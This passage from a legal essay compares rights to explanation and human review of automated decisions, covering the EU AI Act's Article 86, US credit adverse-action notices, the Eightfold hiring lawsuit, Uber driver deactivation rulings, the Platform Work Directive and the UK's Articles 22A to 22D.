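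Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose a bank employee considers an applicant's credit score and payslips, then refuses the loan. Before the SCHUFA judgment, many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if a human examined the individual file, even one who tended to follow the machine. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that SCHUFA removed much of the need for a separate right, but they still read Article 86 as somewhat wider, covering any use of a system that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome. A recital complicates this reading because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Article 86 would probably cover the employee's refusal on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading, but might not if the recital's wording is followed.

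The explanation should also be broader than under the GDPR, since it covers the whole decision, including what the humans did. The applicant could learn, for example, that the employee never opened her payslips, which would give her something to complain about that a description of the model would not reveal.

The right has several limits. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create exceptions. Some systems on the list do not count as high-risk because they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this exemption covers systems designed for such minor uses, but not high-risk systems that an organisation claims to have used in only a minor way. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR therefore limits its scope, though lawyers have not settled how far.

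CK may not have been able to use Article 86. The Act applies only to AI systems, and a formula that gives a few factors equal weight may be too simple to count as one. Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system to make the decision. D&B ran the scoring and the phone operator refused the contract, so each might have referred her to the other.

Article 86 does not give anyone a right to human review. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that protection against the decision itself depends on the law of the relevant field, such as credit or employment law. An applicant whose refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR could therefore get a good explanation under the AI Act without anyone having to reconsider her case.

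### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Under the new Article 113, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the new Article 113 does not mention it. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date still applies to provisions without dates of their own.

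The law firm SZA writes broadly that companies providing or deploying high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to meet their obligations, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the dates did not move for obligations the amendments do not specifically address. Steptoe's account fits the wording better, though SZA may only have been summarising.

However, the wording does not settle the matter in practice. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, so it is already clear which systems it covers. Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, has also been postponed. Until December 2027, an applicant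 might have a right to an explanation under the Act without anyone having to tell her that AI was involved.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems put on the market or into service before the postponed chapter starts to apply, "this Regulation" binds operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved along with the new deadlines. Taken literally, this exempts banks from Article 86 as well as from the technical requirements. The table shows what this would mean for private banks' credit-scoring systems, leaving the GDPR aside.

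| System | Date of refusal | Article 86, read literally with Article 111(2) |
|---|---|---|
| In use since 2025, unchanged | October 2026 | Does not apply |
| In use since 2025, unchanged | October 2028 | Does not apply |
| In use since 2025, significantly redesigned in early 2028 | October 2028 | Applies |
| First used in early 2028 | October 2028 | Applies |

On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but covers no system until December 2027, because any system in use before then counts as an existing one. A court might avoid this odd result by holding that Article 111(2) spares companies from rebuilding old systems but not from explaining their decisions. The text offers little support for that holding, since the only provision it expressly keeps in force for existing systems is Article 5, on prohibited practices. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2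 August 2030 in any case.

For now, an applicant should rely mainly on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too, because the proposal to widen the contract exception in its Article 22 is still pending. That proposal is in a different part of the Digital Omnibus from the AI Act amendments, and the consultancy usd, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on it in the first half of 2027. A wider exception should not remove the right to an explanation, because that right also covers automated decisions that an exception permits.

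### Using an explanation to complain

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that connect Article 86 to the Act's complaints procedure. In BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer first asks for an explanation. If it reveals or suggests a breach of the Act, she complains under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. The explanation would therefore have to help her spot breaches, such as a lack of effective human oversight or the use of biased data. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain.

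This could help with the problem of accuracy, because a supervisory authority can investigate whether an explanation is accurate and a consumer cannot. But the organisation writes the explanation, and a bank is unlikely to volunteer that its staff approve whatever the model recommends. Complaints would be better founded if people could also complain that an explanation was vague or implausible, without first identifying a breach.

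The second step also needs authorities to complain to. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that, a year after the deadline for appointing these authorities, only a handful of member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for them. An authority that supervises AI systems can act against a defective one, but this may not get the complainant her loan. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether the Article 85 right to complain deserves to be called a remedy.

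BEUC argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" information in CK's case should also apply to the AI Act. Metikoš instead hopes for a fresh interpretation that would require simple, readable models and give outside critics as much access as possible. If BEUC's reading is adopted, explanations under Article 86 will have to describe what was "actually applied", but the Court did not say who should check that they do.

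### Austria's model letter

People can already use a template to request an explanation under Article 86. It appears in *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that Research Institute, a Viennese research centre, wrote for the Austrian social affairs ministry. The sender describes the decision and how it affects her. She then asks how much the AI system contributed, what the main reasons and input data were, how the organisation weighted the criteria and why, and what other consequences the decision has for her. In an optional section, she can ask whether a human reviewed the decision, how they reviewed it, and which person or department was responsible.

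Article 86 sets no deadline, but the manual suggests that people should expect an answer within a month, as under the GDPR. It recommends claiming both rights together, which is good advice while it remains unclear how the two rights relate and when Article 86 starts to apply.

The letter is a modest form of dialogue, since the applicant chooses the questions and, according to the manual, may ask for more information if the answer is unclear. For the woman with the stranger's phone bill, the question about input data is the most useful, because an honest answer would mention the bill. The template has no question about what would have changed the result, which would tell her whether the bill was decisive. It also doesn't include a request for the lender to correct its data or decide again. She would have to add both requests herself, and the request for a new decision would have to rely on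 a law other than Article 86.

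## Refused credit: American lists of reasons and the European right to a person's answer

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. They usually do so in a short standard letter, and an applicant who thinks the data behind the refusal is wrong has to dispute it with a different company. In the European Union, by contrast, a directive that began to apply on 20 November 2026 lets applicants for consumer loans ask a person at the lender for an explanation and a review.

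### The American notice

The American duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it takes "adverse action", which usually means refusing the loan, it must send a written notice. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* lists the notice's contents: the action taken, the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination, the agency that supervises the lender, and the reasons.

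The lender may leave the reasons out if it tells the applicant she can request them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to reply (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). This arrangement is weaker because an applicant who doesn't ask never learns why the lender refused her.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on what counts as a reason. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The notice must include every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would puzzle her.

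The notice can still be very terse. The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The CFPB also considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help. That may well be right, but its commentary cites no research for it, and much less seems to be known about how applicants read these notices than about how to write them.

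Lenders can use a sample form instead of drafting the letter themselves. In August 2026 the regulation still included ten sample forms, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Four are for notifying applicants of adverse action and its reasons.

### From a score to a list of reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor, and lend to everyone whose total reaches the pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The CFPB accepts the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

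Suppose the woman whose credit file includes a stranger's phone bill applies to an American lender with a pass mark of 600 points, a figure invented for this example.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 190 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
| Debt compared with income | 140 | 150 | 10 | 185 | 45 |
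| Length of credit history | 130 | 155 | 25 | 160 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 160 | 110 | None | 115 | None |
| Total | 580 | 605 | | 660 | |

Payment history is the main reason whichever average the lender uses. If the lender gives two reasons, the second is that her credit history is too short when she is compared with people who just passed, or that she has too much debt when she is compared with all applicants. She might wait a few years after one letter and pay off a loan after the other, although her application and the scorecard are the same in both cases. If the lender gives three reasons, the lists contain the same factors in a different order.

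She would not learn from either list that she was only 20 points short, or whether she would have got the loan without the phone bill. The lender's computer could work out both instantly, but the regulation does not require the lender to report them.

One considerable strength of the method is that an examiner with the scorecard and the application can repeat the subtraction and check whether the lender sent the right reasons. Reasons given in a telephone conversation are harder to check, even with a recording.

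### Models without a column of points

The subtraction works because the model scores each factor separately. In a more complex model, the effect of a late payment may depend on income, age of the account and many other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, and the reasons on the notice are only as accurate as that estimate.

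In a circular, the CFPB (2022) said that lenders still owe specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. It also warned that lenders must be able to validate any post-hoc approximation they rely on. The CFPB (2023) later said that a lender using AI may not simply tick the closest reason on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons if it does not accurately describe the real one.

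Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents effective 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. But ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires accurate ones. A lender that told an applicant "our model is too complex to explain" would still break these rules.

The withdrawal of the 2022 circular probably matters more for the harder question of how good an approximation must be. The commentary calls for accuracy but describes only methods that suit a scorecard. Without the circular, lenders have less official warning that they must test their post-hoc reasons against the model, a test applicants cannot run themselves.

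### Seeing the file and disputing it

The reason "payment history" does not identify which of the woman's payments went wrong. To find out, she needs another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It regulates consumer reporting agencies, which collect information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, employers and insurers. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) quotes the Senate's explanation that people needed such a law because someone who does not know he was refused a loan because of a report cannot "tell his side of the story".

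A lender that refuses credit because of a report must disclose that it used one. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. An applicant may therefore receive two lists in one letter, one of the reasons for the lender's decision and the other of the factors that lowered the score. The lists can differ without either being wrong because they describe different calculations, but an applicant who doesn't know this may find it hard to see how both can be right.

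She can then ask the agency for her file and dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. The burden is therefore on the agency, which has to remove the phone bill unless someone can confirm it. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, her right to dispute the file is substantive, unlike the GDPR's right to contest a decision.

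Suppose her application was complete on 1 March. The lender must notify her by 31 March. If she gets her file and disputes the bill on 10 April, the agency must normally finish investigating by 10 May. Even if the agency corrects her file, neither law obliges the lender to reconsider its refusal, so she has to apply again.

The best-known evidence on how often such errors occur is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of 1,001 consumers and nearly 3,000 of their credit reports, which the agency reported to Congress in 2012. A researcher went through the reports with each participant and helped them identify possible errors. Participants then disputed these through the normal process, and the researchers had the corrected reports rescored.

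About 26% of the participants found at least one error that might affect their score. After they disputed the errors, the agencies changed at least one report for 21% of all participants, or roughly four in five of those who disputed something. The score changed for 13%. For about 5%, it changed enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

These figures are good evidence for giving people a way to correct their data. They are weaker evidence of how many reports were wrong, because agencies must also delete correct entries that they cannot verify in time. They also do not show what people achieve on their own, because the participants had an expert helper and there was no comparison group that read the reports alone. The study may therefore be evidence for dialogue as much as for disclosure, but it cannot separate the two. The researchers also did not select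 people who had just received a refusal notice, so the study does not show how often notices lead to disputes.

The FTC later went back to 121 participants whose disputes had left some entries unchanged. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but the process had not convinced them that the information was right.

The way agencies investigate may be part of the explanation. In *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), the CFPB found that the three large agencies passed about 85% of disputes to the company that had supplied the data, generally without the supporting documents consumers had sent. For the woman, that company would be the phone operator that confused her with somebody else. If it checks only whether its records contain an unpaid bill under her name, it will find one and wrongly confirm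 the debt.

The agencies have since gained the means to forward documents, so the finding describes an older system. However, the CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance aimed at such failures: a 2013 bulletin on reviewing all the relevant information in a dispute, a 2022 circular on reasonable investigations, and a 2021 opinion on matching records to people by name alone. As with the circulars on complex models, the statute itself has not changed.

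### Trying to extend disputes to job applicants' scores

A lawsuit against Eightfold, a California company that sells hiring software, tests whether these dispute rights also cover AI scores of job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it on 20 January 2026 for themselves and other applicants. They say Eightfold compares a candidate's skills and past jobs with those the employer wants, predicts the candidate's future job titles, and combines the results into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5. Employers can sort candidates by score, and the complaint alleges that they often discard the lowest-scoring candidates before anyone reads their applications.

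Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web addresses containing Eightfold's name. She did not get an interview for either. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that she never received a copy of the report on her or a chance to correct it. They do not know her scores, so they cannot show that a low score kept her from getting the jobs. They do not need to show this, because they claim that Eightfold ignored the required procedure.

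The FCRA gives job applicants earlier notice than it gives borrowers. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first send her a copy, so that she can dispute errors while the job may still be open. A borrower usually learns about the report only after being refused. If the plaintiffs are right, Kistler should have received a copy and had a chance to dispute errors before PayPal turned her down.

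Eightfold denies the allegations. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company, in its motion to dismiss, argued that it makes software employers use internally to analyse what applicants provide. The plaintiffs allege that it also draws on outside sources, including LinkedIn and other public profiles. The disagreement matters because a company that assembles dossiers on people for many employers looks much more like a credit agency than an employer assessing a CV with its own tools does.

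The case began in a state court and is now before a federal court in the Northern District of California. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) identifies three questions for the judge:

- whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency
- whether its scores are consumer reports
- whether the FCRA's exemption for information about a company's own dealings with the consumer applies

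In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the FCRA can cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, which would have helped the plaintiffs, but it withdrew that circular too in May 2025. Epstein Becker Green points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, so the judge has to interpret it without the circular.

Eightfold can cite *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, a 2015 decision from the same federal district. A LinkedIn search tool helped employers find people who had worked at the same companies as an applicant. A magistrate judge held that its results were not consumer reports, according to Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015). The comparison is limited because a Match Score evaluates the applicant, unlike a list of possible former colleagues.

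Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September. If she lets the case continue, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what Eightfold collected and how employers used it.

A win for the plaintiffs would also raise a problem that credit files mostly avoid. An applicant can prove that she never worked for a company listed in her profile, but it is much harder to dispute a prediction that she has a poor chance of success, or a label such as "introvert". Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions that label among those that Eightfold allegedly assigns. The right to dispute facts would let her correct the inputs and perhaps have her score recalculated, but it would not clearly let her argue that the software gives too much weight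 to job titles, or entitle her to an answer if she did.

### The European right to a person's answer

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 gives a loan applicant the right to human intervention from the lender if the assessment of whether she can repay involves automated processing of personal data. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to express her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The lender must also tell her that she has this right.

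The word "involves" avoids most of the problems that "solely" causes in Article 22 of the GDPR, because the applicant does not have to prove how heavily an employee relied on the score. She can also go to the lender, which can grant the loan, unlike the credit agency in the SCHUFA case.

A lender may not know how a credit agency calculated an applicant's score. According to LawPlayer's copy of the directive, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, so "the agency gave you a low score" should not be enough. Lenders will probably need contracts that require agencies to supply these details. Without them, a lender's employee could have nothing useful to tell the applicant.

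The article is also less definite about the result than about the conversation. She can "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review, although the review is part of the human intervention that she has a right to obtain. The article sets no deadline for the review and does not specify which errors require the lender to change its decision. The directive allows the loan only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay, so a reviewer who accepts that the phone bill belongs to a stranger would have to redo the assessment without it.

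Article 18(7), as LawPlayer reproduces it, gives firmer protection to people who have already been granted a loan. The lender cannot later cancel the loan, or change it to the borrower's detriment, on the ground that it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. An applicant refused by mistake, by contrast, gets a right to ask the lender to look again.

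Because this is a directive, consumers depend on national laws to put it into effect, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2023). Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France and Slovakia as having fully transposed it, France in September 2025. Chambers' *Malta's Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II* shows that Malta's financial regulator was still explaining its planned changes on the day of the deadline. Germany's government presented a draft bill in September 2025, and parliament was still discussing it after the deadline, according to JD Supra's *Buy Now, Pay Later*, which gives 20 November 2026 as the expected start date for the new rules.

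In a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, an applicant generally cannot enforce it against a private bank, though she can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR where it applies. Even in France the right is only a few weeks old, so there is no record yet of how many people use it or how often a review changes the decision.

### What a standard letter can and cannot do

One advantage of the American letter is that applicants usually receive it without asking. The European right depends on a request, so Edwards and Veale's objection that few people make one applies more strongly to it. A uniform letter also treats shy and confident applicants alike. Regulators can check thousands of letters for missing reasons or late dates, but would find it much harder to compare thousands of conversations.

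Some of the letter's faults are choices the regulation permits, and the lender could correct them without any dialogue. It could name the phone bill and the agency that reported it, and say that it would have approved the woman without that entry. This would still be static documentation, but she would know what to dispute and that the dispute is worth her time. The lender could generate this explanation automatically for every applicant whose refusal depends on a single entry.

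Even a better letter cannot take account of her evidence, because the lender wrote it before she had a chance to explain that the bill was not hers. Describing the lender's mistake accurately does not correct it. Under American law, she has to ask the credit agency for a correction and then start the loan application again. Article 18 lets her show her proof to the lender while she still wants the money, which is a real improvement if the person who answers can change the decision. It would be most useful for her to get the specific letter automatically, with the name of someone at the lender who must consider her reply by a fixed date.

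## Dismissed drivers and the laws that require a human answer

When Uber closes a driver's account, the driver immediately loses the income from working through the app. Uber says that people check such decisions before they become permanent, but drivers have argued in court that the check is a formality. Two recent laws, one in the EU and one in the UK, give people in their position a right to have a human look at the decision.

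### Four messages about fraud

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber, which has its European headquarters in the city, and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the drivers.

Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber told each of them that it had deactivated the account because of fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described the alleged behaviour.

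A driver can hardly disprove a charge of "fraud" without knowing which trips it concerns. Uber's privacy notice did not help, because it contained only a general statement that the company used automated decisions to deactivate fraudulent users. That statement is also hard to reconcile with Uber's later defence that people had made these decisions.

The drivers used Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and calculated fares, and how Ola arrived at a "fraud probability score" (Metikoš, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2023).

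### Why the court doubted the review

Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two employees on its risk team then investigated. It said internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed fraud. If this was true, the decisions were not "solely" automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

The lower court had believed Uber. According to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of that ruling, two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, and the judge accepted this as human intervention. The appeal court overturned this, finding that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

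Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers who received the vague messages. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team based a decision on a conversation with a suspended driver.

The employees in Kraków may have studied each file carefully and left no record of it. But the ruling makes the company show that its review was real, which seems right, because a dismissed driver can't find out what happened in the risk team's office.

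The fourth driver lost because Uber said, without dispute, that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make human intervention plausible. The closure therefore fell outside Article 22, and the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused to explain its system. The only driver who got a conversation thus lost the legal right to learn how the software had worked, even though an interview shows only that a human took part, not that the interviewer gave the true reasons or was open to persuasion.

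Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to information to solely automated decisions. The Dutch text of Article 15 can be read more broadly, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment came eight months after the Amsterdam rulings and may have narrowed this gap in drivers' protection. A driver could now argue that a fraud alert is itself a decision if the risk team draws strongly on it.

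### What the court ordered and what Uber sent

The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their "weighting" at an aggregate level, so that the three drivers could understand the reasons for the decisions. It also ordered access to the personal data behind the deactivations, so the drivers could check its accuracy. Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that it would help people evade its fraud controls. The court answered that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information instead of refusing everything.

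Six months later, on 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about a human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing useful about the software. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid giving insight into its business model. ADCU, a union, was on the winning side, but it quotes the ruling at length.

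The court was satisfied with Uber's explanation to another driver. Uber said that an automated rule used the number of rides for which the driver received a cancellation fee, the number of completed rides, and the ratio between them. The rule signalled possible fraud because the driver had collected an unusual number of cancellation fees in a short time.

That explanation fits in a short letter and is far more useful than the word "fraud". The driver could look up the cancelled rides and show, for instance, that the passengers had not turned up. But the explanation leaves out the ratio that triggers the rule's alarm, so the driver would have to ask someone whether explaining three of the cancellations would be enough or whether it would take thirty.

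Uber played down the April rulings. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quotes the company as saying that they concerned only a few British drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

### A fine of €825 million

A much larger case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds: Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and it had not told them enough about this. Uber has appealed.

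Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers when it suspected fraud, for example because they appeared to have taken detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, sometimes deactivated them permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation. The parties disagreed about the same fact in 2023, and the courts will again have to decide what Uber's staff did.

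Uber also calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine would be about €6.5 million for each of those drivers. But that count covers one year out of five and leaves out drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total (The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026)).

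A separate lawsuit concerns decisions that drivers may not notice. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a claim by a Dutch foundation, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides drivers are offered and what they earn. The foundation collected trip data from drivers who had requested access to their own records, and gave it to the consultancy Oxera. In a preliminary estimate, Oxera found that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures come from Uber's opponent, and Uber has yet to answer them in court. They still illustrate a use of individual rights that Edwards and Veale's criticism overlooks, because drivers who pool their data may find a pattern even if each would learn little by asking why one fare was low.

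### The Platform Work Directive, step by step

The EU's Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who work through apps, about 43 million in the Union. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that under the directive only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Article 11 regulates what the worker can demand afterwards. It would apply, for example, if a platform closed a driver's account because its software detected several long detours, when the driver had been avoiding a closed bridge.

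1. The driver can ask for an explanation, in speech or in writing, of any decision that an automated system took or supported.
2. The platform must name a contact person with whom the driver can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. This person needs the training and authority to do the job.
3. For serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must also give its reasons in writing, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
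4. The driver can ask for a review. The platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.
5. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it. If it cannot, it must offer compensation.

Article 11 comes closer than any other law in this area to requiring dialogue, and its steps come in a sensible order. The driver can first learn from the contact person that the problem is four trips in the second week of May, and so knows to send proof of the bridge closure with the request for a review. Without that conversation, the driver might send only a general statement that they are honest, and the reviewer would have no reason to change the decision.

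The word "supported" also brings cases like the fourth Uber driver's under Article 11. A platform cannot avoid the article by showing that an employee interviewed the driver, because it applies whenever software contributed to the decision.

The duty to correct, the last step, applies only if the decision infringed the worker's rights, which a mistaken decision may not do. A driver wrongly accused of fraud would presumably argue that closing the account broke the contract, or that the platform had used inaccurate data. National courts will have to decide how far the duty extends. The directive also requires the contact person to have enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but not necessarily enough to reverse it.

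### Who has the right so far

Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. France's labour minister had already said the country would be late.

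On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times reports in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late governments to the CJEU, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Meanwhile, most of Europe's drivers have to rely on the GDPR, as do borrowers in countries that are late in implementing the Consumer Credit Directive.

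### The British bargain

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in effect since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Where such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the affected person information about it and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22C itself contains the duty to give information, unlike the EU's Article 22.

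In exchange, organisations may automate much more. The old Article 22 prohibited these decisions, with a few exceptions. Article 22B keeps tight conditions for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, and bars solely automated decisions that rely on one legal basis for using data. Otherwise, an organisation may automate these decisions if it has an ordinary lawful reason for using the data and provides the safeguards.

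This exchange is defensible because the old prohibition gave organisations a reason to add an employee who signed whatever the computer proposed. An organisation that can automate openly has less reason to pretend that a human decides, and the person affected at least gets an explanation and a review. A refused borrower may care more about correcting the stranger's phone bill than about whether a human saw the first refusal.

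ADCU took the opposite view in 2023, when Parliament was considering an earlier, similar bill. Its general secretary, James Farrar, accused the government of "dismantling the few protections workers do have". The strongest argument for ADCU's view is that a prohibition also protects people who never complain. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because automating the suspensions was itself unlawful. A British driver in the same situation today could not object to the automation alone unless it involved sensitive data. Otherwise, the driver would have to show that Uber had not provided the safeguards or had no lawful reason for using the data.

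The exchange therefore looks fair only if many people use the safeguards and the reviews correct mistakes. Companies also still have some incentive to pretend that a person was involved in a decision, because the safeguards apply only if no human being was meaningfully involved, and a company that can point to a reviewer escapes them. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. Ministers could use it to rule out the kind of review that the Amsterdam court called symbolic, or to approve reviews that are only slightly better.

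### What the regulator expects

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was still a consultation draft in late June, so details may have changed since. It is also meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

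The ICO's chapter on safeguards, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), requires an organisation to explain the outcome in the person's own case. It may not simply repeat its privacy notice, the easiest form of static documentation. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Organisations should use systems that leave an audit trail of the key decision points. The lender should also tell the applicant how to challenge the decision when it announces it.

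According to the ICO, explaining the reasons for a decision lets people judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and send relevant evidence. If the explanation is vague, they may ask for a review just to find out what happened.

An organisation must respond to a challenge within one month, or within three if the case is complex. That wait may be tolerable for someone refused a loan for a new kitchen, but a driver locked out of the app could go three months without income from it before learning the result. Neither Article 22C nor the draft chapter requires the company to restore the account in the meantime.

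The table compares the two regimes.

| | EU: Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | People who work through platforms | Anyone affected by a significant decision |
| Role of the software | It took or supported the decision | It decided without meaningful human involvement |
| May software dismiss someone on its own? | No | Usually yes, with safeguards |
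| Explanation | On request, plus written reasons for serious decisions | Information about the decision |
| Conversation | A contact person must discuss the facts and reasons | The person may state her case, but nobody has to discuss it |
| Time limit for a reply | Two weeks | One month, or three in complex cases (draft guidance) |
| If the decision was wrong | Correction or compensation, if it infringed the worker's rights | A reviewer must be able to change it |
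| Status in December 2026 | National law in four member states | In effect |

The directive gives workers more than the British articles do at almost every step, but it covers only people who work through platforms. The woman refused a loan could therefore use the British articles but not the directive.

### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

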